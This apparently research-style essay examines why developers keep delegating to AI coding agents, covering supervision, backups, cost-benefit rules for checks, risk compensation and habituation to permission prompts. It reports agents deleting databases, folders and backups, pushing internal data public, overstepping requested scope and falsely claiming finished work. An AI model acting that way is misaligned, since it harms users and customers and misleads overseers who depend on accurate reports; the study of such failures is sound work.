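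*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), the dissertation behind that paper, describes four experiments. A statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. Two operators with the same trust and self-confidence could still behave differently because of their biases, which matched their general attitudes to automation. Operators also monitored automation more often when they distrusted it.

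If developers are similar, greater skill should reduce delegation unless trust in the agent rises too. Surveys of computer users only partly support this. In *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, a 2019 paper on which tasks people would hand to AI, willingness to delegate was linked most strongly to trust, especially the belief that the machine was capable (a correlation of 0.52 when people judged their own tasks). Self-confidence seemed to matter less. *What Needs Attention?* (2025) found that developers' confidence with computers helped predict whether they intended to use generative AI, along with trust, risk tolerance and enthusiasm for technology. But this includes confidence in using the AI tool, so it differs from an operator's confidence in working without the automation.

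Developers who are sure they can write better code than an agent may still delegate to save hours of work. One developer in a study by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because the study might have prohibited using AI on them.

### Confidence in supervising

Suppose a developer gets a certain kind of job right 97% of the time by hand, and an agent gets it right 90% of the time. If the developer catches and fixes 80% of the agent's failures, delegating gets the job right 98% of the time, probably with less work. If the developer catches only 20%, delegating gets it right 92% of the time, which is worse than doing it by hand.

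Delegation breaks even when a developer catches 70% of the agent's failures. Developers who are confident of catching more than that have a good reason to delegate, however good they are at the job themselves. But they can't easily check what share they catch, because they don't know how many failures they missed.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, looked at how much autonomy 448 Microsoft developers would accept. They used a scale with five levels:

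1. The AI has no role.
2. The AI suggests, and the developer does the work.
3. The AI does the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer signs off.
4. The AI decides and acts unless the developer stops it.
5. The AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

Most developers accepted AI doing work under their oversight. Those with more experience of AI tools or a higher tolerance for risk accepted more AI autonomy. Feeling accountable for a task made developers less willing to let AI act on their behalf, while finding a task demanding made them more willing to let it make decisions.

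Experience with AI may teach people to supervise it, but it may also just make them comfortable with it. Risk tolerance isn't a skill. The link with demanding tasks is slightly worrying, since a task that is hard to do may also be hard to check. Choudhuri and colleagues asked what developers wanted over the next one to three years and didn't observe the settings they used. They also excluded 412 people whose written answers had too little content to classify, so the sample may lean towards developers with strong views.

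Some of the most skilled users have described what they don't delegate. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) analysed the writings and one recorded session of four well-known engineers who adopted agents early, including Willison. All four settled the purpose, constraints and success criteria before delegating, and kept decisions about architecture for themselves. Engineers also set up the sandboxes and ways to recover earlier versions. A 2026 survey found that agents were much more involved, but humans were still accountable.

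Ververs and colleagues chose the four engineers partly because they were highly capable, and didn't compare them with weaker engineers. The study therefore describes how confident engineers supervise agents, but doesn't measure how much harm their supervision prevents.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more. The nine who had an agent write code in their own area of expertise reviewed every change. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps, but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

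Three others were working on unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and tested what the program did, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages. Huang and colleagues count this as control too. It is supervision, but it would be less likely than reading the code to reveal a fault that doesn't affect the visible result.

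### Blaming the prompt or the setup

Developers' confidence in their ability to supervise an agent can change how they interpret an incident. If they blame a failure on a vague prompt, a missing rule or a badly chosen permission, they have something to fix and less reason to distrust the agent. Grigorev blamed himself and rebuilt his safeguards. An engineer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) said similarly that security flaws "come from people, not from the tools".

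This can be correct and useful. Developers can't retrain the model, but they can change what it has access to. If an agent deleted a database with a token that should never have been in the project, replacing the token prevents the agent from doing so the same way again, even if the model's behavior doesn't change. The developer has learned something about the system and can reasonably keep delegating other work.

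A developer's confidence becomes an illusion of control when they believe a fix has reduced the risk but it hasn't. They can often check this by testing whether the fix would have prevented the harm.

| What the developer blames | Fix | How to test it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A token with too many powers | Issue a narrower one | Try a forbidden operation on test data |
| An ambiguous request | Name the exact files | Run both versions repeatedly in a disposable copy |
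| A missing written rule | Add it to the project instructions | Repeat the situation many times, since the model may ignore the rule |
| Not paying attention | Resolve to be more careful | Very hard to test |

One trial may be enough to show that a token no longer works, but checking that an agent follows a written rule takes more trials. If the agent would still break the rule in 10% of cases, a developer would have only a 10% chance of seeing that in one trial, but a 96% chance of seeing it at least once in 30.

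Most developers will probably skip these tests and see whether the next few weeks go well. Suppose an agent does serious harm once per 1,000 sessions, and after an incident the developer adds a rule that has no effect. The rule will still seem to have worked if the next 200 sessions pass without serious harm, and there is an 82% chance that they will. The chance is about even for the next 690 sessions.

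Self-blame can also keep a developer's trust in an agent from falling, however often the agent fails. The developer may attribute one failure to the prompt, the next to the project instructions and a third to a long session. Even if each explanation is true, an agent that needs a perfect prompt to avoid deleting files is less dependable than one that doesn't, and the developer's trust should reflect that. Counting every failure, including those with a good excuse, would help developers judge how much to trust the agent.

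### A little control goes a long way

People may not need much control to become comfortable with an imperfect system. Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested this by asking people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and use either their own predictions or a statistical model's. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

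The first study had 288 participants. Among those who could not change the model's predictions, 32% chose to use the model. That share was 76% among those who could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule ten of its 20 predictions.

The second study, with 816 participants, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted change to each prediction | Share who chose the model |
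| :--- | ---: |
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

The differences between the last three rows could easily be due to chance. Yet an adjustment of two percentiles could at best reduce the model's average error from 17.5 to 15.5. In a third study, people who had been able to adjust the predictions were more likely to think the model was better than they were and to choose it again.

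This may partly explain why developers keep delegating after incidents. An agent's user can rewrite the prompt, add a rule, press Esc or refuse a command, which is far more control than anyone had in these studies. If two percentiles of control were enough to persuade people, adding one line to a project's instructions might be enough to make a developer willing to delegate again, whether or not the line makes the agent safer.

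Control improved people's results in the experiments because it made them more willing to rely on a model that predicted better than they did. A small amount of control over an agent is likewise useful to a developer who would otherwise not use the agent for work it does well. But that control is harmful if it makes the developer willing to let the agent run unchecked against a production database. The participants also knew the model's average error, whereas developers rarely know how often their agent does damage.

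Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan that is closer to the situation with agents. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The experiment compared approving each action, leaving the decision to an automated reviewer, and writing policies in advance. The policies people wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either alternative. When people could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask", which left the decision until later, and a person explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

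Writing a policy therefore gave people more say over the agent without making them better at stopping it. To call this an illusion of control, we'd also need to know how safe they thought their policies were.

### Do developers know how well they are doing?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) is the best-known evidence that skilled developers can misjudge their own work with AI. In this randomised trial, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

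Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and the developers would think it had taken 48.

The developers knew the code they were working on, and lost time is much easier to notice than a missed security flaw. Even so, they thought the tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. Willison suspected that the tools take a lot of learning and that some participants hadn't yet done enough of it. That might explain the slowdown, but it doesn't explain why the developers misjudged it.

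The 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, who supplied more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new recruits were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

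METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because developers who relied heavily on AI were harder to recruit. Between 30% and 50% of participants also withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so their recorded times were unreliable. METR believes developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much faster.

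So the developers who now say that agents speed them up may well be right, and the gap between belief and measurement may have narrowed, though the second experiment doesn't show whether it has. The reluctance to work without AI is also relevant to Lee and Moray's comparison. These developers, who had a median of ten years' experience, were reluctant because they didn't want to spend the extra time, and nothing suggests that they had lost confidence in their ability to code.

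Surveys show much larger gains than the experiments. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) began surveying 57 people at a technology company in May 2025, while the first trial was still under way, for *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*. Of the respondents, 42% had more than 20 years' experience, and 88% thought AI assistants made them more productive. The respondents did different work from the trial's participants, so they weren't necessarily mistaken.

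A year later, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff reported the smallest increases in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

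Developers who misjudge how fast they work with AI may still be good at supervising it. Estimating how long a task would have taken without AI is difficult, whereas noticing that an agent has opened the wrong folder might be easy. But overconfidence about supervision is less likely to be corrected than overconfidence about speed. Developers can time their work, but if they miss a dangerous action that happens to do no damage, their confidence stays the same.

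The same problem affects developers' understanding of agents. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% said they fully understood how agents behaved, but 62.6% doubted whether agents did what they claimed to be doing.

### Does expertise help to catch harm?

Bappy and colleagues watched 14 engineers do short coding tasks with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The tasks involved security problems that the instructions didn't mention. None brought up security in their first prompt, although the researchers had just interviewed them about it, and only two caught any of the problems.

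One engineer noticed that the agent's code took a user's identity from the incoming request instead of from the login session, so anyone could have edited another user's profile. The same engineer said that flaws come from people. Developers can therefore take responsibility for the result and also check it carefully. The other engineer asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised one the engineer hadn't thought of.

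Bappy and colleagues grouped the engineers by whether they had started work before, during or after the spread of AI tools. One of the six in the earliest group caught a problem, as did one of the four in the middle group and none of the four in the latest. They concluded that this kind of experience didn't reliably predict who would catch a flaw. But with so few people, the study could have missed even a large advantage. Nobody in it had more than five years' experience, so the results are weak evidence about engineers who have worked for 20 years.

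The study also concerns insecure code, and spotting a destructive command may take different knowledge. A developer can read code very well and still not know what a cloud provider deletes along with a database. Even developers who know this may not check, since most of the careful code reviewers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed often approved at least one type of action without close review. There seems to be no published experiment comparing how many planted harmful actions novices and experts stop in realistic agent sessions.

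But even experts who are no better at detecting harm can reduce it by choosing what to delegate. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 33 responses described agents as suitable for simple tasks and one as unsuitable. For complex tasks, three described them as suitable and 16 as unsuitable. Eight respondents considered agents unsuitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work, and none considered them suitable. For deployment infrastructure, the count was eight unsuitable to three suitable.

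Choosing well which tasks to delegate can greatly reduce the time spent on repairs. In the invented example at the beginning, infrastructure commands were about 5% of the agent's actions but caused 99% of the expected repair time. A developer who ran those commands themselves would avoid nearly all of that time, even if they never caught a bad edit.

Experts may also notice sooner when an agent is drifting from the task. Eight of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues observed said agents might do more than asked, such as creating extra files or rewriting whole sections. Several followed the agent's displayed reasoning and stepped in. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt their agents nearly twice as often as new users, although many of those interruptions are unrelated to safety.

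In a study by Huang and colleagues, 11 of the 13 developers observed and 65 of the 99 surveyed said expertise was critical to using agents well. However, the researchers recruited the survey respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, and watched the other developers for only 45 minutes each on tasks they had chosen. People probably check an agent's work more carefully with a researcher present. The study also didn't measure how many of the agents' mistakes the developers missed.

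Skill may also lead people to take more risk. A developer who supervises well can give an agent harder work, wider access or several jobs at once, and so lose some of the safety that the skill provided. Experts' agents could then cause less damage per task than novices' agents, but about as much per month.

Expertise probably helps most after something has gone wrong. Someone who understands version control can use it to undo an agent's bad edit in seconds, as several developers in Huang and colleagues' study did. A novice might instead ask the agent to repair the damage, and the agent might make it worse, as Tolochko's did with his garbled code. But even an expert needs something to restore from, and Grigorev could recover only because there was a copy he hadn't known about.

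## Do backups make it reasonable to keep delegating?

Backups can justify letting an agent do more without review, but only if they can reverse the harm and the agent can't destroy them. Developers sometimes discover only after an agent has caused damage that their backups don't meet these conditions.

One Cursor user kept a duplicate of a project folder as a temporary backup. In March 2025, the user planned to delete the duplicate and then set up a proper backup. The user first had the agent confirm that the main folder held the latest version of every file, and thought this was enough protection. The agent then suggested a command to delete the duplicate, but when the user clicked to run it, the command deleted both folders. According to the user's forum post, *Agent deleting files*, the user lost a day's work and spent $140 on recovery software, which brought back only some of the files.

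### What each safeguard brings back

| Safeguard | What it brings back | What it leaves exposed |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Git commits on the same machine | Any committed version of a file | Uncommitted work, files Git doesn't track, and the history itself |
| Git commits pushed to a remote service | The same, even if the agent wipes the disk | Work not yet pushed, and remote branches the agent can overwrite |
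| Editor checkpoints | Files as they were before recent edits | Changes the editor didn't record, and the checkpoints themselves |
| Machine backups | Most files on the disk | Work since the last backup, and backup disks the agent can write to |
| Database snapshots | The database at the time of the snapshot | Later records, and snapshots the agent's login can delete |
| Sandbox | Nothing, unless the agent worked on a copy | Everything inside it that the agent can change |

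Git restores only what someone has committed. Zhong and colleagues point out that it also skips files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder called `.git`, which an agent can delete along with everything else. Pushing commits to a remote service solves that problem, but developers tend to put it off early in a project.

In *Help needed asap!*, Jonneal3, a developer for six years, reported that Cursor's agent had started deleting a new app after about a week of work. Jonneal3 clicked stop as fast as possible and reopened the editor, but 90% of the app was gone, along with the chat history and restore checkpoints. The editor's separate record of file changes was also empty. Jonneal3 had been planning to set up Git that night. No one in the thread established exactly what deleted the files.

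Other participants recommended backups that this kind of accident wouldn't affect. One suggested storage that isn't always connected to the computer. Another kept every project in a cloud drive with a revision history, which had made it possible to recover files after mistakes with Git. The revision history is essential because a drive that only mirrors the folder would delete its copies too.

Restoring can also destroy work. If a developer rolls a whole disk back to a snapshot from the morning, they may lose their own afternoon edits. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of the coding agent Aider who ran its undo command on a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted changes. A user of another agent, Kilo Code, found that reverting undid the main agent's edits but not those of the sub-agents it had started.

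A database snapshot protects against an agent only if the agent's login can't delete it. Grigorev's automatic snapshots disappeared with his database, and Crane's backups were in the same volume as the data. Protecting a snapshot usually means keeping it in a separate account or locking it for a fixed period.

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't undo any of it. Zhong and colleagues also found reports of sandboxes blocking ordinary work, such as running test suites, building projects and using graphics processors. When a command fails this way, the harness offers to run it outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off.

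YoloFS, a filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, closes several of these gaps. It holds back every change until the user accepts it and takes a snapshot after each command, including for files that Git ignores. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked right to the agent, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without it and asked the user fewer questions. But YoloFS can't undo what an agent does to a remote database.

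### How often recovery works

Hapuarachchi looked for public reports of people using recovery features in real work with 38 agent programs, 26 of them coding agents. The features included undo commands, approval prompts and logs. Of the 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the other 10 were unclear. Only one of the 15 reports about rolling back the agent's changes described a full recovery.

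These figures are weak evidence of how often recovery fails, because 98 of the 128 cases rest only on GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks. Language models also did the initial classification, although Hapuarachchi checked every result. Still, the reports show that recovery features fail in ordinary use often enough that a developer shouldn't assume an untested one will work.

Logs worked better than any other feature. They led to a full recovery in seven of 25 reports and never failed outright, because people could use the record of what the agent had done to work out what to repair.

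Developers can't be sure that a backup will work until they have tried restoring it. The nightly backup may have been copying the wrong database for months, or the only copy of its encryption key may be on the machine that the agent wiped. Developers can find such faults by restoring a backup to a spare machine and checking that the recent data is there.

### Harm that no backup reverses

Restoring a file from a backup doesn't help once a stranger has read the password in it. The developer can replace the password but can't take back whatever the stranger has already copied. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 incidents, attacks and test results involving AI agents, includes 72 that caused harm in the real world. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, and another ten involved disclosed data. For example, coding agents pushed internal screenshots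 to public repositories under employees' accounts.

Customers can suffer even when all the data is restored, as Crane's customers did. An agent can also send an email, charge a card or publish a broken release, and restoring a backup doesn't undo those actions.

Programmers sometimes handle such effects by pairing each action with another that offsets it, such as a refund for a charge. Several research systems do this for agents, but Hapuarachchi found no coding agent that offers it. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no real opposite.

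### When is a check worth its cost?

Whether a developer should check the agent's actions or rely on a backup depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the agent does serious harm in a session
- *d*, the chance that the check catches it
- *r*, the chance that the backup works
- *R*, the cost of restoring from the backup
- *L*, the full loss if the backup fails
- *c*, the cost of the check

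When harm occurs, the developer pays *R* if the backup works and *L* if it doesn't, which averages out at *rR* + (1 − *r*)*L*. Multiplying by *p* gives the expected loss per session, and a check removes a fraction *d* of that. So the check is worth making when:

*p* × *d* × [*rR* + (1 − *r*)*L*] > *c*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent does serious harm in one session in 1,000, that restoring a backup takes 3 hours, and that redoing all the lost work takes 500 hours, or about three months. Without a backup, the expected loss is 0.001 × 500 hours, or 30 minutes per session. With a backup that works 95% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.001 × (0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 500) hours, or about 1.7 minutes per session.

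| Chance that the backup works | Expected loss per session | Share of the loss due to failed backups |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| No backup | 30 minutes | n/a |
| 50% | 15 minutes | 99% |
| 80% | 6.1 minutes | 98% |
| 95% | 1.7 minutes | 90% |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 63% |

If backups work 95% of the time, about 90% of the remaining loss comes from the cases in which they fail. Making restores more dependable would therefore help far more than making them faster. Raising the success rate from 95% to 99% would save about 20 hours over 1,000 sessions, so a monthly half-hour restore test would save much more time than it took if it achieved that.

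#### What a check is worth

If a session has 30 permission prompts and the developer spends four seconds on each, answering them takes two minutes. Without a backup, that is worthwhile if it prevents more than about 7% of serious harm. With the 95% backup, answering them isn't worthwhile even if it prevents all serious harm, because the remaining expected loss is only 1.7 minutes.

A developer with that backup could still gain by reading only the few commands that might delete something. If this takes 20 seconds per session and catches 80% of serious harm, it saves 80 seconds on average. If the developer is so used to these prompts that reading them catches only 20%, it saves only the 20 seconds it takes. A check that rarely catches anything is hard to justify with a decent backup, but without a backup, catching even 20% would save six minutes per session.

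#### Three ways to get the sum wrong

*r* should be the chance that the backup works after the agent has done damage, which may be much lower than the success rate of restore tests. Suppose 99% of tests succeed, but one harmful action in four also destroys the backup, which can happen when the agent has access to both the data and the backup. Then *r* is about 74%, and the expected loss is 7.9 minutes per session instead of 29 seconds.

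Developers can also forget about harm that backups don't cover. If one harmful action in ten leaks something or hurts customers, with the same 500-hour loss, the expected loss with a 95% backup rises from 1.7 minutes to 4.5. It's better to calculate the expected loss separately for each kind of action, because excellent file backups don't make it any safer to let an agent read passwords.

The average also hides large differences between developers. Over 1,000 sessions, the 95% backup leaves an expected loss of about 28 hours, but most developers would lose nothing or a few hours, and about one in 20 would lose three months of work at least once. A large company can absorb a three-month loss, but a founder whose firm would close might sensibly add more checks than the rule recommends.

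### What developers gain by delegating

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, 72% said agents reduced their mental effort, and 76% said agents justified their price. Engineers at every level of experience told Bappy and colleagues that agents saved them time, and one said that jobs that used to take a month or more now took less than a week. Another admitted to becoming lazy about security and not reading code line by line, but still thought the gains outweighed the risk.

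Developers also reported problems with agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 65% had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. Half of respondents said both that agents lightened their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding. Most (59%) worked without an agent when it would be quicker or easier to do a task themselves.

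The measured gains are smaller and less certain. In its second experiment, METR estimated speed-ups of 18% and 4%, or about 11 minutes and 2 minutes per hour of work. If each session replaces an hour of work, an expected loss of 30 minutes would exceed either gain, while a loss of 1.7 minutes would leave some of both. With these invented losses, a good backup could determine whether delegating saves time.

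But a large gain from using an agent doesn't by itself justify leaving it unchecked. Suppose an agent saves an hour, and spending 20 seconds reading its delete commands prevents 80 seconds of expected loss. The hour saved is a good argument against banning the agent, but the developer should still read the commands, because doing so saves another minute on average.

The argument for fewer checks is much stronger when the agent would otherwise sit idle. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by 5 a.m. If the agent had stopped for permission at 10:05 p.m., he might have lost the night's progress. Vorwerck doesn't say how much correction the pull requests needed, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to feature satisfied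 customers.

Zhou is more cautious with some actions than others. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and everything in it, and he reviews anything the agent writes about another team's code before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but checks every tool call when a session touches production infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against the mistakes the agent could plausibly make and how catastrophic they would be. This is close to the rule above, but without the numbers.

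### Who bears the loss?

"Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman told Vorwerck. But other people often lose more than the developer who is responsible. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 49% of respondents worked with sensitive data and 38% with production systems, where much of the harm would fall on customers or an employer.

Suppose only 50 of the 500 hours lost would be the developer's own. With the 95% backup, a check that catches 80% of harm then saves the developer about 15 seconds per session and saves everyone combined about 80 seconds. If the check takes 30 seconds, it saves time overall but takes the developer more time than it saves them. Developers who consider only their own time will therefore check too little, even if they judge the agent's reliability perfectly.

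A similar problem arises with insurance. *Optimal Cyber-Insurance Contract Design for Dynamic Risk Management and Mitigation* (2018) models a computer user who chooses between strong and weak protection while an insurer covers part of any loss. As the insurer covers more, the user tends to choose weaker protection, and so faces more risk than without insurance. This result comes from mathematics rather than from observing real users. A backup differs from insurance because it reduces the total loss instead of passing it to someone else.

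Employers can make the problem better or worse. One of Bappy and colleagues' interviewees said executives were pushing AI adoption without understanding its vulnerabilities. A developer in Wu and colleagues' survey said AI created more work than it removed, but added, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." Half of respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who felt more pressure to keep up with others were somewhat more likely to say this.

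Other employers hold developers back. Nuro ruled out skipping permission checks altogether because of security and legal concerns, and Gusto gives agents narrowly limited permissions before auto mode makes any decision. These examples don't show how common either kind of pressure is. Still, developers have an incentive to skip checks, because a manager can notice slow work every week but may never notice a skipped check. Unless the company rewards care, its developers will probably take more risks with its data than it wants.

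### Do backups make developers take more risks?

A developer who feels protected by backups may let the agent do more, which would offset some of the protection. People raised the same concern about car safety half a century ago.

*Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found evidence that American drivers had taken more risks since the government began regulating car safety. Peltzman concluded that deaths outside cars offset any lives saved inside them, according to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977). Researchers call this risk compensation. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with his theory of risk homeostasis. The theory holds that people have a target level of risk, which depends on the costs and benefits of cautious and dangerous behaviour, and that accident losses depend on that target, not on how dangerous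 the surroundings are (Hoyes, *Risk homeostasis theory*).

People can take less care when they are protected (compensation) without aiming for a fixed level of risk (homeostasis). *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* makes this distinction for masks. A developer with a good backup might check less simply because damage is now easier to repair, which is the right choice under the decision rule. That developer would be compensating but would still end up better off.

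#### The disputed evidence

According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most tests of car-safety rules have found some offsetting behaviour, but those tests used state or national totals, which can't show how individual drivers changed. Studies after Peltzman's also reached different conclusions about the size of the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the safety devices' own benefits far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or none. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, Peltzman's results have since proved erroneous.

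Evidence from other safety measures is mixed too. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data and found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home after mask orders, though it was unclear whether this increased infections overall. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), people wore an eye tracker attached to either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in a laboratory test, where it couldn't protect them from anything. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reports that, on real bicycles, one study found helmets had no effect on speed and others found that men rode faster with one.

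These findings suggest that compensation occurs in some settings but is usually partial. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises Hedlund's 2000 review, which concluded that compensation depends on whether people can see the safety measure, how effective they think it is, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. All four could easily favour compensation among developers, who know they have a backup, may well believe it works, want to save time and can turn off prompts in seconds.

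#### What it would mean for agents

Compensation is unlikely to cancel the whole benefit of a good backup. In the example, the 95% backup cuts the expected loss by a factor of 18, so developers would have to suffer serious harm 18 times as often, or in about one session in 56, before the benefit disappeared.

Harm that the backup doesn't cover is a bigger worry. Suppose a developer with a new backup relaxes enough to make every kind of harm three times as likely. The expected damage from deleted files would still fall to a sixth of what it was, but the expected damage from leaked passwords would triple. Peltzman made a similar claim about cars, whose safety features protect the people inside but not pedestrians.

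#### Is there evidence among agent users?

Nobody seems to have tested whether developers check less after setting up a backup. The closest evidence is indirect. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, 34 of the 175 usable answers (19%) mentioned limiting or undoing the damage from mistakes, for instance with rollbacks or sandboxes. In effect, these developers said they would compensate for better protection by giving agents more autonomy.

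Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees worried less about permissions when an agent was in a sandbox. Zhou usually runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode and checks on them only when he needs to, which also fits the theory. But sandboxes and auto mode are meant to prevent harm, while backups are used to repair it, so people may respond differently to backups.

Wu and colleagues, however, found no link between agents' autonomy and developers' use of safeguards. If compensation were strong, developers with more safeguards should give agents more autonomy. The survey can't rule out a weaker effect, or one that is masked because cautious developers both add safeguards and delegate less.

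A company could settle the question by introducing automatic backups for randomly chosen teams and comparing their permission settings with other teams' over the following months. It would also need to record which actions the teams stopped checking, because better backups make it sensible to let more file edits through but not to let the agent read more passwords.

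## Does repeated approval wear down attention?

Developers can also stop checking without deciding to. Someone who leaves every permission prompt on may still start clicking "yes" before reading the command. A third of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful over time.

Psychologists have described three processes that could wear down attention during repeated approvals: habituation, complacency and the rare-target effect. Each can lead people to approve something they would have refused if they had been paying attention.

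### Habituation

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues write in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it and unconsciously compare later warnings with that model. If a new warning seems to match, they rely on the model and give the screen less attention.

Repeated warnings can start to wear down attention almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to show that visual processing dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and dropped further after that.

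Vance and colleagues also tested whether habituation changes what people do. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked apps on their own phones every weekday, using an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The students had been told to reject any app that asked for any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had passed a quiz on those four.

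Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. In another group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the rate fell only from 87% to 76%.

Changing the warnings' appearance prevented about two thirds of the 32-point fall, which suggests that much of it was due to habituation. Some of the students may also have become less careful because they had installed risky apps and nothing bad had happened, but this could have occurred in both groups, so it doesn't explain the 21-point gap between them.

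Attention partly recovers with rest. After a break of at least a day, the odds that a student would reject a risky app were about 2.2 times as high. But these students saw fewer than five warnings a day, while a developer may see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts and get much less rest from them.

Habituation can also spread to warnings a person has never seen. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues found that people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning, especially if the two looked alike (*The Fog of Warnings*, 2019). They attributed this to the resemblance, not to fatigue. A 2025 paper with the same title adds that habituation may spread even when people can consciously tell the two apart.

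Permission prompts seem especially likely to cause habituation, because a prompt to delete a folder has much the same layout as a prompt to run tests. A developer who has approved 500 test runs may therefore already be habituated to the prompt when they see their first dangerous command.

### Complacency

Complacency means monitoring an automatic system too little because it usually works. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked it to having other work to do at the same time. A developer who is writing code in one window while an agent works in another could miss even the first dangerous prompt, before any habituation.

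Most of the evidence from developers is self-reported. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. Another interviewee said it was impossible to follow what several sub-agents were doing at once.

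These accounts don't separate the effects of competing tasks from those of tiredness or boredom. An experiment could help separate them by having developers supervise one, two or four agents and counting how many dangerous commands they stop, but nobody seems to have published one.

### The rare-target effect

People are also bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for targets in a long series of images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

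Training doesn't remove the problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six of the radiologists later examined all 100 in a session where cancer was common. The miss rate was much higher during normal work than in that session. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that airport screeners are also prone to missing targets when they are rare, and that this effect is hard to reduce.

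Even rarer targets can be much harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

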